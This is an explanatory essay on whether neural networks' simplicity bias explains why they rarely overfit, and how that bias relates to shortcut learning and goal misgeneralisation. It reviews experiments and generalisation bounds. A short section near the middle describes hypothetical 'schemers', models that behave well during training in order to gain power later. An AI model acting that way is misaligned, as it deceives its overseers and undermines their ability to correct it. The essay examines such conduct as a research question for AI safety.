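# Simplicity bias in neural networks: does it prevent overfitting, and does misgeneralisation depend on it?

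## Overfitting and misgeneralisation are different failures

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when many functions would fit their training data equally well. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cow", through layers of arithmetic that use adjustable numbers called weights. Large networks have enough weights to memorise all their training data, yet they usually do well on new data of the same kind, and many researchers attribute this to simplicity bias. But the same bias can also lead a network to learn a simple rule that fits every training example and still differs from the rule its designers intended.

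The connection between overfitting and misgeneralisation matters for AI safety. Neural networks often perform well on new data, and some people see this as a reason to expect that advanced AI systems will end up with the goals their developers intended. Others think this performance has no bearing on goals. Both groups talk about "generalisation", but a failure to generalise can mean either overfitting or misgeneralisation, which have different causes and remedies.

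### Training loss, test loss and the gap between them

Training starts from random weights. An algorithm, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, runs a few examples at a time through the network, computes a number called the loss that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Training loss is the average loss over the examples used for training, and test loss is the average over examples the developers held back.

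Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical study of why deep learning works, set out the standard formal definitions for classifiers. The empirical error of a classifier is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong, when that example comes from the same distribution (the same source, with the same probabilities) as the training examples. The generalisation gap is the difference between true risk and empirical error. Practitioners cannot compute the true risk directly, so they estimate it on examples held back from training. The definition of the gap depends on the assumption that old and new data share one distribution.

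### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose someone trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows on grass and 500 of camels on sand. The example is based on a real result. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed a recognition system's output for photographs of cows in different places. The system labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99, but for a cow on a beach it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", and not "cow". In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this into a thought experiment in which a network minimises its training error with a "simple cheat", classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

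Three rules would all fit the 1,000 photographs. One is a lookup table that stores every photograph with its label and flips a coin for any picture it does not contain. Another outputs "cow" if the ground is green and "camel" if it is beige. The last goes by the shape of the animal. In an idealised world where every ordinary cow stands on grass and every ordinary camel on sand, the shares of correct answers are these:

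| Rule | The 1,000 training photographs | New photographs of the same kind | Cows photographed on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Ground colour | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Animal shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lookup table overfits. Overfitting means fitting the training data well but doing badly on new data from the same distribution. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, applies the word to any fit closer than one should expect, even when predictions on new data stay excellent. The definition used here also requires bad predictions on new data.

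The ground-colour rule has no generalisation gap. It fails only after a distribution shift, when the situations a model meets differ from those it was trained on. A model misgeneralises when it does well on new data from the training distribution but follows an unintended rule, which becomes apparent once conditions change. Image recognition researchers usually call this shortcut learning. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a single formal definition of a shortcut, but finds that all the competing definitions describe a feature that is easy to learn and performs well on standard test sets.

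The last column of the table shows that a competent wrong rule can do worse than no rule. On cows standing on sand, the lookup table gets half the answers right by luck, and the colour rule gets none. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar distinction for agents, meaning systems that act rather than classify. After a shift, an agent may stop taking useful actions, or it may keep all its skills and use them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper uses the term goal misgeneralisation only for the second case and describes it as more dangerous, since a skilled agent can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

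Ordinary improvements can then make a system's behaviour worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with an internal model of how the world responds to its actions. Better predictions would make the agent more competent in new surroundings, but if its measure of success is systematically wrong, they would also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Similarly, a camera that records colour more accurately makes the classifier's colour rule more reliably wrong about cows on beaches.

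### Why some bias is unavoidable

The 1,000 photographs fit all three rules, and countless others. Ten new photographs can be labelled "cow" or "camel" in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and for each of these some function gives exactly those labels and also fits all the training photographs. Only one of the 1,024 labellings is right on all ten, and their average score is five out of ten, the same as random guessing. A learner that treated every fitting function as equally good would therefore have learned nothing about new photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues say the lesson of the "no-free-lunch" theorems is that every learning algorithm must have an inductive bias, which will suit some problems and not others.

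Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists its sources as the architecture (how the layers connect), the choice of training data, the loss function and the optimisation algorithm. The paper illustrates the role of architecture with a toy problem of telling stars from moons, in which each shape always appeared in the same two corners of the picture. A standard fully connected network sorted the shapes by location, a shortcut that a convolutional network could not have taken because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image.

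Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also base their account of misgeneralisation on the fact that two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well on the training data but differ on later data. Which one training finds depends on the inductive bias and on chance, such as the random starting weights. Chance can have a large effect. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, adapted one image classifier to blurred pictures, without labels, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. The quantity being minimised ended between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, while accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The experiment tested adaptation after training, but in training too, a good score on the objective does not determine what the model will do.

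Many different functions can fit a modern network's training data because the network is overparameterised, meaning that it has far more weights than training examples. In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones. Common networks still fitted them almost perfectly, although random labels leave nothing to learn except the list. Training can therefore reach something like a lookup table, so it seems unlikely to be limited to a few well-behaved functions. Yet the same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels. By definition, an inductive bias led training to a function that generalises. Whether that bias is towards *simple* functions is a further claim.

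### What a preference for simplicity buys

A simplicity prior is an inductive bias that gives simple functions more weight before any data are seen. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it should be a soft preference that leaves every function available, rather than a hard limit on what the model can express. He gives the example of fitting a curve w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … with many terms to a set of points, with a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the points lie on a straight line, infinitely many settings of the coefficients fit them exactly, and the penalty selects the straight line. If the points need a bend, the model can still use the higher terms, but it incurs a larger penalty. Wilson compared a curve with terms up to x², an unpenalised curve with terms up to x¹⁵, and the same x¹⁵ curve with the penalty on problems of varying complexity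 and size. The penalised curve matched or beat the other two throughout.

An old inequality makes the benefit exact. Give each rule *h* a prior weight P(*h*), fixed before anyone sees the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true risk ≤ training error + √( [ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2*n* )

where *n* is the number of training examples. If the prior halves the weight for every extra bit in a rule's description, ln(1/P(*h*)) is the number of bits times 0.69.

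Some invented lengths for the cow classifier illustrate the inequality: 20 bits for the colour rule, 200 for the shape rule, and at least 1,000 for the lookup table, which needs a label for every photograph. All three have zero training error. With 1,000 photographs and δ at 5%, the inequality caps the error on new photographs at about 9% for the colour rule and 27% for the shape rule. The cap for the lookup table is at least 59%, which is higher than the 50% error of a coin flip and so guarantees nothing useful. A preference for short rules therefore steers away from the table, and a stronger preference does so more firmly.

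But the colour rule gets a better guarantee than the shape rule. This is correct, because the inequality applies only to new photographs from the same distribution, which excludes the beach photographs. A stronger preference for simplicity therefore works against overfitting and may cause misgeneralisation. Whether it does depends on the rules' description lengths, which were invented for this example. If the grass and sand had varied so much in colour and light that a rule about the ground took 300 bits, the same preference would have picked animal shape.

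Sterkenburg and colleagues also question whether simplicity bias helps prevent overfitting. The inequality holds for any prior, including a bad one, but it is informative only if the rules that fit the data happen to be short under the chosen prior. A rule's length depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, calling a rule "simple" makes an unstated, substantive assumption about which functions suit the problem.

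### What a test set and more data can do

A held-out test set shows that the lookup table fails on new photographs. If we set aside 200 of the photographs before training, the table scores 100% on the other 800 and about 50% on the 200. The colour rule and the shape rule each score 100% on both sets. Geirhos and colleagues say that nobody can tell such rules apart using test data from the training distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues add that the routine practice of shuffling all the data before splitting them makes the problem worse, because it destroys the record of where each picture came from, which could have shown which correlations vary from place to place.

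This failure can be detected by testing the model on data that differ systematically from the training set, in this case pictures of cows on beaches. To build such a test, someone must already suspect that the model is relying on the ground in the picture, and must know the right answer. Knowing the right answer is easy for animals, but Geirhos and colleagues observe that for complex problems the intended solution is usually hard to state formally, which is why people use machine learning for them.

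The two failures also respond differently to more data of the same kind. A rule that gets one new photograph in ten wrong has less than one chance in 10⁴⁵ of classifying 1,000 training photographs without a mistake. The colour rule makes no mistakes on ordinary photographs, so adding more of them will never eliminate it. The lookup table can also be extended to fit any number of photographs, but it needs another entry for each one, while the shape rule stays at 200 bits. Any preference for short descriptions therefore counts more heavily against memorising as the data grows. At 100,000 photographs, the cap on the shape rule's error has fallen from 27% to under 3%, while the cap for the table is still 59%.

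Geirhos and colleagues report that, in practice, shortcuts rarely disappear as datasets grow. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) explains that more data help when they weaken the correlation between the shortcut and the label, but do little when they share the existing data's bias, such as similar backgrounds.

Data of a different kind do help, though perhaps less quickly than one would hope. Suppose 10 of the 500 cows stand on sand. The colour rule now makes 10 mistakes, which a large network can correct by memorising the exceptions. Picking out 10 photographs among the 510 on sand takes about 68 bits, so "ground colour plus a list" takes 88 bits, still fewer than the 200 bits for the shape rule. With 50 cows on sand, the list alone takes about 238 bits, so the shape rule is shorter. These are toy numbers again, but they suggest why a network can keep a shortcut despite a handful of counterexamples.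 Arjovsky and colleagues instead keep photographs from different places apart, say one set with 80% of its cows on pasture and another with 90%, and look for a rule that works equally well in both.

### From classifiers to goals

A model is misaligned if its goals or behaviour differ from the intended ones in situations that matter, regardless of its training score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. Developers may specify the wrong goal, or they may specify the right one but the model learns something else that looked the same in training.

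A schemer is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later for its own goals. Carlsmith (2023) popularised the term in *Scheming AIs*, a report on how likely training is to produce schemers.

A schemer would belong in the same row of the table of scores as the colour rule, because it too would get full marks until conditions changed. But the colour rule passes its tests because grass and cows go together, whereas a schemer passes because it understands that it is in training and benefits from passing. No one has established that such models arise by themselves. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, places the harmful acts seen in current models in a grey area between accident and lasting intent, and says it is unproven that models have stable goals of undermining human control.

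A network's effective parameter count measures how much of its capacity the learned solution uses. The raw number of weights is a poor guide to complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the curves sin(αx), which have only one adjustable number, α, but can match any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

Three questions can now be put precisely.

1. **Is the simplicity prior of real networks strong enough to prevent overfitting?** Networks can memorise and mostly do not end up with useless lookup tables, so some bias is at work. It could be a strong general preference for simple functions, or a weaker one that happens to suit the data people collect.

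2. **Does misgeneralisation depend on that?** In the cow example one preference produces both results, removing the table and installing the colour rule. If real networks work the same way, the rarity of overfitting says little in favour of good goals, and might even count against them.

3. **Would misaligned models be more complex than aligned ones?** If they used more effective parameters, a simplicity prior would work against them, and a measurement might give them away. Carlsmith sees considerations on both sides for schemers. So many goals would motivate scheming that training could pick an especially simple one, but a schemer also has to work out that good behaviour serves its plan and keep checking for a chance to drop it, and that reasoning takes up capacity too.

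## The case that networks have a strong built-in preference for simple functions

Since 2018, a group of physicists around Ard Louis at Oxford has tried to measure how strongly networks prefer simple functions, and whether that is enough to prevent overfitting. In their view, a network favours simple functions even before training, because of the way its weights determine its outputs. They hold that training rules out the functions that do not fit the data and usually ends at one the network favoured from the start.

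### What a network computes when its weights are random

The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's weights the function that the network computes with those weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) based their explanation of generalisation on this map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many settings give the same function. For instance, if all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Some functions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than others. The probability P(*f*) that randomly drawn weights produce the function *f* serves as the network's prior.

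Algorithmic information theory gives the reason to expect simple functions to be probable. It measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Suppose someone types bits at random. The chance of typing a given string of 128 alternating zeros and ones is 1 in 2¹²⁸. But if a computer runs the bits as a program, and some 20-bit program prints that string, the chance of getting it is at least 1 in 2²⁰. Running the bits as a program doesn't make an irregular string more likely in this way, because no short program prints it. In a network, the weights correspond to the program and the function the network computes corresponds to the printed string.

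Valle Pérez and colleagues take over a bound that other researchers had derived for a wide class of input-output maps:

P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

Here K(*f*) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the map but not on *f*. Each extra bit of complexity divides the upper bound on a function's probability by 2ᵃ. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the group mostly uses Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct substrings in the list of a function's outputs, much as a file compressor would.

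The bound holds for maps that have a short description and send many inputs to the same output. It sets an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be rare, although functions that turn up in random draws usually have probabilities close to the limit. The theory gives the form that a bias will take if there is one, but it does not prove that any given map is biased, so the case rests on experiments.

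The simplest experiment uses Boolean functions, computed by a network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The inputs can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, which could express almost all of these functions, and drew up to 10¹⁰ random settings of its weights. If every function had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

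Some functions came up again and again. Their probabilities followed Zipf's law, the pattern word frequencies follow in ordinary text, with the *r*-th most common function having a probability of about 1/(89*r*). The most common function therefore accounts for about 1% of all draws. If the law holds over the entire list, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though 10¹⁰ draws can show only the first ten or so. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, gave similar results. The group also sampled random weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Again, the more probable labellings were simpler.

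Quantum neural networks, which process data with adjustable quantum circuits, can be flexible without having this bias. Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, proved that with one common way of encoding the data, a circuit that can express every Boolean function has no bias towards any of them. Another encoding did produce a simplicity bias, but the circuit could not compute parity (whether the number of ones in the input is odd), even with three inputs.

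Pointing also found that two further encodings seemed to favour simple functions but actually favoured functions whose outputs were nearly all 0 or nearly all 1. Such functions have low Lempel-Ziv complexity, but so does the alternating pattern 0101…, on which these circuits did badly. By her account, ordinary networks have a broader bias towards simplicity and generalise well on both kinds of pattern.

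### How strong is strong enough

Suppose the network trains on 64 of the 128 rows of a Boolean function's table and has to predict the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that agree with all the training rows. A learner that picked among them uniformly at random would average 50% accuracy on the unseen rows and rarely get more than 65%.

A preference for simple functions can help, but complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, because each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions. If each function's prior probability falls as 2^(−*a*K), then all the functions of complexity K have a combined probability proportional to

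2ᴷ × 2^(−*a*K) = 2^((1−*a*)K)

If *a* is below 1, this total grows with K. Each simple function is still more likely than each complex one, but there are so many complex functions that a random draw will nearly always produce a complex one. At *a* = 1 the two exponentials cancel, and every level of complexity has the same total probability. Above 1, the simplest functions dominate. The preference is therefore strong enough to offset the number of complex functions if *a* is at least about 1.

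A rough calculation shows what this means for learning. A typical wrong function gets half the rows right, so each training example eliminates about half of the wrong functions' remaining probability, while the true function loses nothing. The true function outweighs all the wrong ones together once the number of examples reaches roughly

*a*K + (1−*a*) × 128

where K is the true function's complexity and 128 bits is the complexity of the most complex functions in the system. For a true function with K = 20, the learner needs about 20 examples at *a* = 1, 47 at *a* = 0.75 and 74 at *a* = 0.5. With no preference at all it needs the entire table. (The exact sums add up to seven examples to these figures.)

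A weak preference still has some effect in this small system, but it has much less in a large network, because the second term grows with the complexity of the most complex functions the network can express. If that complexity is ten million bits, a network with *a* = 0.99 would need about 100,000 examples just to offset the 0.01 by which *a* falls short of 1.

### Turning the preference down

A correlation between probability and simplicity does not prove that the bias causes good generalisation, because some other property of neural networks might be responsible. For years nobody could change the bias enough to check. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, changed it by varying σ, the spread of the random weights before training, in networks with the tanh activation function (the curve that each neuron applies to its summed input).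 If σ is small, the network is in an "ordered" regime, where similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. If σ is large, the network is "chaotic", and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

They first sampled 10⁸ random settings of a ten-layer network on the seven-input Boolean problem. With σ = 1, every level of complexity had nearly the same total probability, as expected if *a* is about 1. With σ = 8, complex functions had most of the probability. This chaotic network was still biased towards simplicity, since its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But the average function has a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so the simplest functions each had a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

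Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 rows from 1,000 random starting points for each of several target functions. On simple targets, the ordered network made far fewer errors on the unseen rows. Its advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose uniformly among the fitting functions did no better than chance. As the theory predicts, the chaotic network usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the function the ordered network learned most often was usually simpler than the target. A strong preference for simplicity can therefore lead a network to learn functions that are too simple, even when it reduces errors.

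Another experiment suggests that having complex functions available is not enough on its own to make a learner worse. It discarded any solution above a complexity limit, then varied the limit. The uniform learner's error rose steadily as the limit increased. The ordered network's error hardly changed once the limit was high enough to admit the target, because the network seldom chose the more complex functions that a higher limit allowed.

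Changing σ also changes how training proceeds, so one could object that the chaotic network simply trains badly. Mingard and colleagues partly answer this objection by predicting, without any training, the complexity of the functions that trained networks would find. They multiplied the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K by the probability that the most accurate functions of that complexity would fit a random training set of the given size. The products closely matched the results of training, for both networks and for targets of different complexity.

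The evidence from real images is less direct. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, test error rose with σ and the number of layers, and random networks became more likely to produce complex labellings. The ordered network lost much of its advantage when the experimenters corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, making the target more complex. But these systems are too large for the full prediction, so the argument that the same principles apply rests on the similarity of the patterns. The experimenters also failed to make the preference for simplicity much stronger than it is in ordinary networks, so their results show that weakening it does harm but do not establish whether its usual strength is best.

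### Architecture or optimiser

If one can predict trained networks from untrained ones, gradient descent would seem to add little of its own. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by comparing two probabilities. They fixed a training set and a test set, and identified each function by the labels it gives to the test examples. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, stopped each when it first got every training example right, and counted how often each function appeared. Then they estimated how often the same function would appear if one drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data. This second probability is the Bayesian posterior, since it is the prior P(*f*) restricted to the functions that agree with the training data.

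The two probabilities correlated well across several architectures, several variants of gradient descent, and data that included images and film reviews. The estimated posterior varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the training data, and training mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest posterior, which were simple and had low error. Mingard and colleagues (2020) conclude that the parameter-function map is the main source of generalisation and that the optimiser makes "second order" differences, for example through the batch size and learning rate.

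Nobody could do that much random drawing directly, so the researchers estimated the posterior with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that describes a network exactly only when its layers are infinitely wide. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that conclusions from infinite width do not carry over to practical networks.

On very small problems, however, one can draw weights at random until a setting fits. Chiang, Ni and colleagues call this "guess and check" in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (ICLR 2023). It uses no gradients or small steps towards a solution, so any generalisation must come from the network and the data. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 for LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, and kept a draw only if it labelled every training picture correctly. The task was to tell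 two classes of picture apart after 2 to 32 training examples. A function that labels at random fits 16 examples once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples once in about four billion, which is why the experiments stop at 32.

The networks that passed did about as well on new pictures as networks trained by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues explain this with the volume hypothesis, the claim that training tends to find the functions that take up the most space among the low-loss weight settings. If good solutions fill most of that space, any method that reaches it will probably find one.

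Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, after rescaling their weights to a standard size. They rescaled the weights because making all the weights of a LeNet larger can lower its loss without changing any of its answers. They acknowledge that gradient descent would do much better if the networks were not matched by loss, because most of the guessed networks have higher losses. They also tried two other gradient-free methods on larger training sets, one of which adjusts a single weight at a time. Both reached accuracy similar to that of gradient descent, but they search step by step rather than sample at random, so the group does not count the result as direct support for the volume hypothesis.

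*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the guess-and-check results hold with a different loss function but disappear if one replaces the network with an "unbiased learner", an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions. On this account, random weights generalise because nearly all random settings of an ordinary network compute something simple, and a simple function that fits the training data will usually fit new data too.

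Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and found that its starting weights had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are large for this network. They produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero when the network first gets every example right, and gradient descent then has almost nothing left to reduce. Practitioners normally scale the starting weights to the size of each layer. Guess and check is indifferent to this choice, since rescaling a layer changes none of the answers. For 2,000 networks that learned to tell handwritten 0s from 7s after 16 examples, the average test accuracy was:

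| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent with standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chance error is 50%. Guess and check reduces it to 17.2% and ordinary training to 3.7%, so the architecture alone gives about 70% of the improvement that ordinary training gives. That is a good result for a method that only checks whether a guess fits the data, but the optimiser's further reduction is large for a second-order effect. Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks found by guess and check, which already fit the data perfectly, and nearly all of them improved. They infer that the best solutions occupy only a small part of the space of fitting weights, contrary to a strong reading of the volume hypothesis.

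Network size also affects the two sources of bias differently. Wider networks usually generalise better, and Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess and check improves with width too. Peleg and Hein found that this improvement in guess and check depends on how the loss is rescaled, and that their own rescaling reverses the trend. Average accuracy, which needs no rescaling, rose with width for trained networks but stayed about the same for guessed ones. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent, which in wider networks finds solutions with more distance between the training examples and the boundary between the classes. Extra layers mostly hurt both methods, at least with so few examples, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

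Mathematical results do not settle the matter either. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network in which the weights are a series of matrices multiplied together. In this model, guess and check provably gets worse as the matrices become wider and better as their number (the depth) increases. The LeNet experiments found the opposite for depth, so its effect must vary with the setting.

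Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, offer the most general support so far for the view that the architecture is enough. They consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights someone has drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit *n* training examples. Suppose that a much smaller network, of width *w* and depth *d*, could explain the data. One can build the small network into the large one in a great many ways, because most of the large network's weights can then vary without affecting the result. These "lifted" copies take up so much space that they crowd out the settings that fit the data but generalise badly. The error is at most of the order of

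*wd*WD / *n*

up to logarithms and a constant. For a network 1,000 neurons wide and 10 layers deep, and a small explanation with width 5 and depth 3, the top of the fraction is 150,000, whereas the network has about 10 million weights. The network does not need an example for every weight.

The constant grows with the number of inputs and outputs, so the guarantee for photographs is much weaker than this. The bound also gets worse as the network gets wider. It still applies if an adversary has corrupted some of the labels, but if a fixed share ε is wrong, the error is only guaranteed to stay below about Wε. With 1,000 neurons per layer, one wrong label in a thousand is enough to make this guarantee useless. The theorem does establish that a uniform choice among weights can be very far from a uniform choice among functions, even in a deep network with continuous weights.

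Random guessing is still an impractical way to train networks. The volume hypothesis concerns the share of *fitting* networks that generalise, and networks that fit the training data can be extremely rare among all possible weight settings. Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that small random changes to a large pretrained language model often improve it on a given task, but that good solutions around untrained weights are too sparse for guessing to work.

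### Bad solutions exist

A network that can fit random labels can also represent bad solutions to an ordinary problem. Chiang and colleagues point out that the LeNet in the guess-and-check experiments can get every training example right and still misclassify 10,000 test examples. One can easily make such a network by adding the test pictures to the training set with the wrong labels, then training until the network fits both the original examples and the mislabelled ones.

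Valle Pérez and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained a standard network with an added "attack" data set. By varying this data set, they moved the network's test error from a few percent to nearly 100%. The solutions with high test error were in sharper regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. Wu and colleagues conjectured that training rarely finds these bad solutions because the regions that lead to them are much smaller. Peleg and Hein report that Huang, Goldstein and colleagues similarly proposed in 2020 that bad solutions might take up less volume than good ones.

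These demonstrations show that bad solutions are hard to produce, since the experimenter has to supply wrong labels that ordinary data do not contain. As before, it is disputed whether such solutions are rare because they are complex or because gradient descent tends not to reach them.

### What the prior can guarantee

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the inequality from the cow example, which caps the error of a single rule, to a learner that chooses at random among many. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version for learners that fit all *m* training examples and pick each fitting function in proportion to its prior probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error ε then satisfies

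−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2*m*/δ)] / (*m* − 1)

where P(U) is the prior probability of all the fitting functions together, or in other words the chance that a network with random weights fits the training data.

The bound can show how much the preference for simplicity helps on a particular data set. On the Boolean problem with 64 training rows, a learner with no preference has P(U) = 2⁻⁶⁴. With δ at 5%, the bound on its error is 56%, which guarantees nothing better than guessing. If the preference raises P(U) to 2⁻²⁰, the bound falls to 29%. A network that is relatively likely to fit the data by chance has a prior that suits them, and it will probably predict well. For scrambled labels, P(U) would be tiny and the bound would correctly give no useful guarantee.

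Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(U) with Gaussian processes and obtained error bounds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that they call relatively tight and that rose and fell with the true error. To apply the bounds to trained networks, they had to assume that gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly. Peleg and Hein's experiments count against this assumption, because gradient descent did better than uniform sampling. Because it did better, the bounds may still exceed the true error, but for trained networks they would then be estimates rather than guarantees.

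Compression bounds avoid the assumption because they apply to a single trained network. Researchers compress the network to a file of C bits, in a format fixed in advance, and apply the inequality from the cow example to the compressed version. The compressed network's error on new data exceeds its training error by at most about √(0.69C / 2*n*). This bound holds however the network reached its weights, and a shorter file makes it tighter.

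For language models, the inequality gives a useful bound only if the model can be compressed a great deal. Suppose a model has a billion weights at 4 bits each, or 4 billion bits in all, and is trained on 10 million independent documents. (We count documents rather than words as examples because neighbouring words depend on one another.) If error is the share of next words the model gets wrong, the inequality allows a gap of over 1,000 percentage points between training and new documents, which is no constraint because the gap can't exceed 100. If the model could be compressed 2,000-fold, to 2 million bits, the allowed gap would be 26 points. With a billion documents, it would be 2.6 points for the compressed model and still above 100 for the original.

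Compressing a model that far usually makes it less accurate, and the bound has to include the compressed model's training errors, so the best bound comes from balancing file size against accuracy. A tight bound proves that the compressed model does not overfit, whatever the optimiser contributed. If the bound is loose, the original model may still generalise well, because there may be a short description that the compression method did not find.

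## The case that the preference is too weak, or is not the explanation

Critics of this account mostly accept that networks favour some functions over others. But they doubt that the preference is strong enough to prevent overfitting by itself, that it helps on every kind of data, or that calling it a preference for *simplicity* explains why networks generalise.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) reported the random-label experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues recount in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used two data sets: CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures in 10 classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. They kept the other training settings the same for true and random labels.

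They also trained networks with and without the usual regularisers, which are additions to training that discourage overfitting. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, data augmentation randomly alters the pictures (by cropping them, for instance), and dropout disables random neurons during training.

| Network and data | Labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
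|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | On | 100% | 89.1% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | Off | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | Off | 100% | 9.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | On | 92.2% | 77.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | Off | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | Off | 95.2% | 0.1% |

Networks trained on random labels did no better than chance on the test set. Memorising those labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones.

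A soft preference for simplicity is compatible with fitting random labels. Every function that fits them is complex, so a learner that prefers simple functions must still use a complex one. The small Inception network also had ample capacity to memorise the labels. Writing down 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, and the network has 1.65 million weights, so it needed to store only about one bit for every ten weights.

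The experiment also shows that the prior does little to hinder gradient descent. On average, a network with random weights produces a given set of 50,000 random labels with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, yet gradient descent finds such a network without much trouble. If the preference prevents overfitting, it must do so by influencing which function training finds among those that fit the data.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisers are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, since the network lost only about three points of accuracy without regularisers. On ImageNet, however, removing regularisers widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 14 points to 40. Data augmentation alone brought test accuracy back to 73%. Augmentation adds knowledge about pictures that a general preference for simplicity does not contain, such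 as the fact that a cropped picture of a cow still shows a cow.

The architecture can supply such knowledge too. A fully connected network with 1.7 million weights also fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly, but without regularisers it got 52% of the test pictures right, compared with 86% for the convolutional Inception network. Valle Pérez and colleagues attribute a simplicity bias to both kinds of network, so the difference probably comes from something more specific, such as the convolutional network's use of the same small filters across the whole picture.

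### Few game levels and repeated text

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could vary how many levels each agent trained on and test it on new ones from the same generator. Their better architecture solved these shares of the levels:

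| Number of training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

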